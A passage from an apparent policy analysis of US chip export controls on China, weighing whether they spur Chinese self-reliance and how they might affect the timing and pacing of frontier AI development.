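### The argument that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Rhodium Group reports that Huang and others also argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste an opportunity to keep China dependent on American ones. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest numbers. Nvidia makes money from selling chips abroad, just as Anthropic benefits from weaker Chinese competitors.

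The best evidence for this argument is China's market for high-end chips, which TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to dominate in 2026. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy Huawei chips they would otherwise reject, and Huawei can use the revenue and experience to improve its next chips.

Anthropic replies that China launched its main programmes for the chip industry years before the controls. It cites an analysis estimating that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Huawei's output could therefore grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia's. China has also restricted American chips that the US had cleared for sale, so it seems determined to replace them whatever the US does.

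The controls would backfire only if they increased Chinese production by more than the compute they take away. In Rhodium's scenarios, strict enforcement with strong Chinese production leads to the same gap in 2030 as looser rules with weak production. So strict enforcement would gain nothing only if it caused the whole difference between weak and strong production. A smaller effect seems more likely, because Beijing was already spending heavily.

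The argument that controls encourage self-reliance applies much better to limits on chip sales than to limits on chipmaking tools. A ban on foreign chips gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on tools makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Blocking chips but leaving the tools available would give China both a reason to expand production and the means to do it. Because self-reliance takes years to build, the objection is serious for a strategy aimed at the 2030s but matters little for one aimed at 2027.

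### What controls do to the first arrival of advanced AI

Chip controls on China could slightly speed up the American frontier. IFP argues that, while chips are in short supply, each one sold to China is one fewer for American organisations. On ChinaTalk's and King's figures, redirecting all the compute that Chinese companies rent to American users would increase those users' compute by about 7 per cent and bring the frontier forward by roughly nine days. The effect would be larger if one leading company got most of the chips.

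The controls could have the opposite effect if the leader used its advantage to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with China while keeping the export controls. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

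A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. According to Parekh, Anthropic already applies a version of this limit internally, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. America's current lead of four to eight months is too short to provide that time. The lead of over two years in IFP's best case would be long enough, but it would require most of the controls discussed here to succeed. A smaller lead might be enough if the leader slowed down without stopping. With the 3.5-fold compute advantage that Parrack suggests, a leading American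 company could match a Chinese competitor's research speed using about 29 per cent of its compute, if the two had equally good models and researchers. It could use the rest for safety, security or customers.

The export controls do not require American companies to use their lead this way, and slowing China does not reduce the competitive pressure among them. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination among companies raise legal problems and would need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

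The controls might also push both countries to hurry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy grew partly out of the belief that whoever first builds human-level AI wins, and that this belief has locked the two countries into a struggle. Anthropic expects the controls to reduce the pressure to hurry, because companies in a close race have more reason to skip safety work than companies with a comfortable lead. Both effects may be real, since a large American lead could relax American developers while alarming Chinese ones. Neither the article nor Anthropic has direct evidence of which effect is larger.

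China's reaction matters most if the United States wants an agreement to slow down together. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle Chinese AI. Such a threat works only if China expects relief in return for agreeing. Washington could restore chip sales or cloud access within months, but lifting tool controls would take years to help China, so offering to lift them is much less useful in negotiations.
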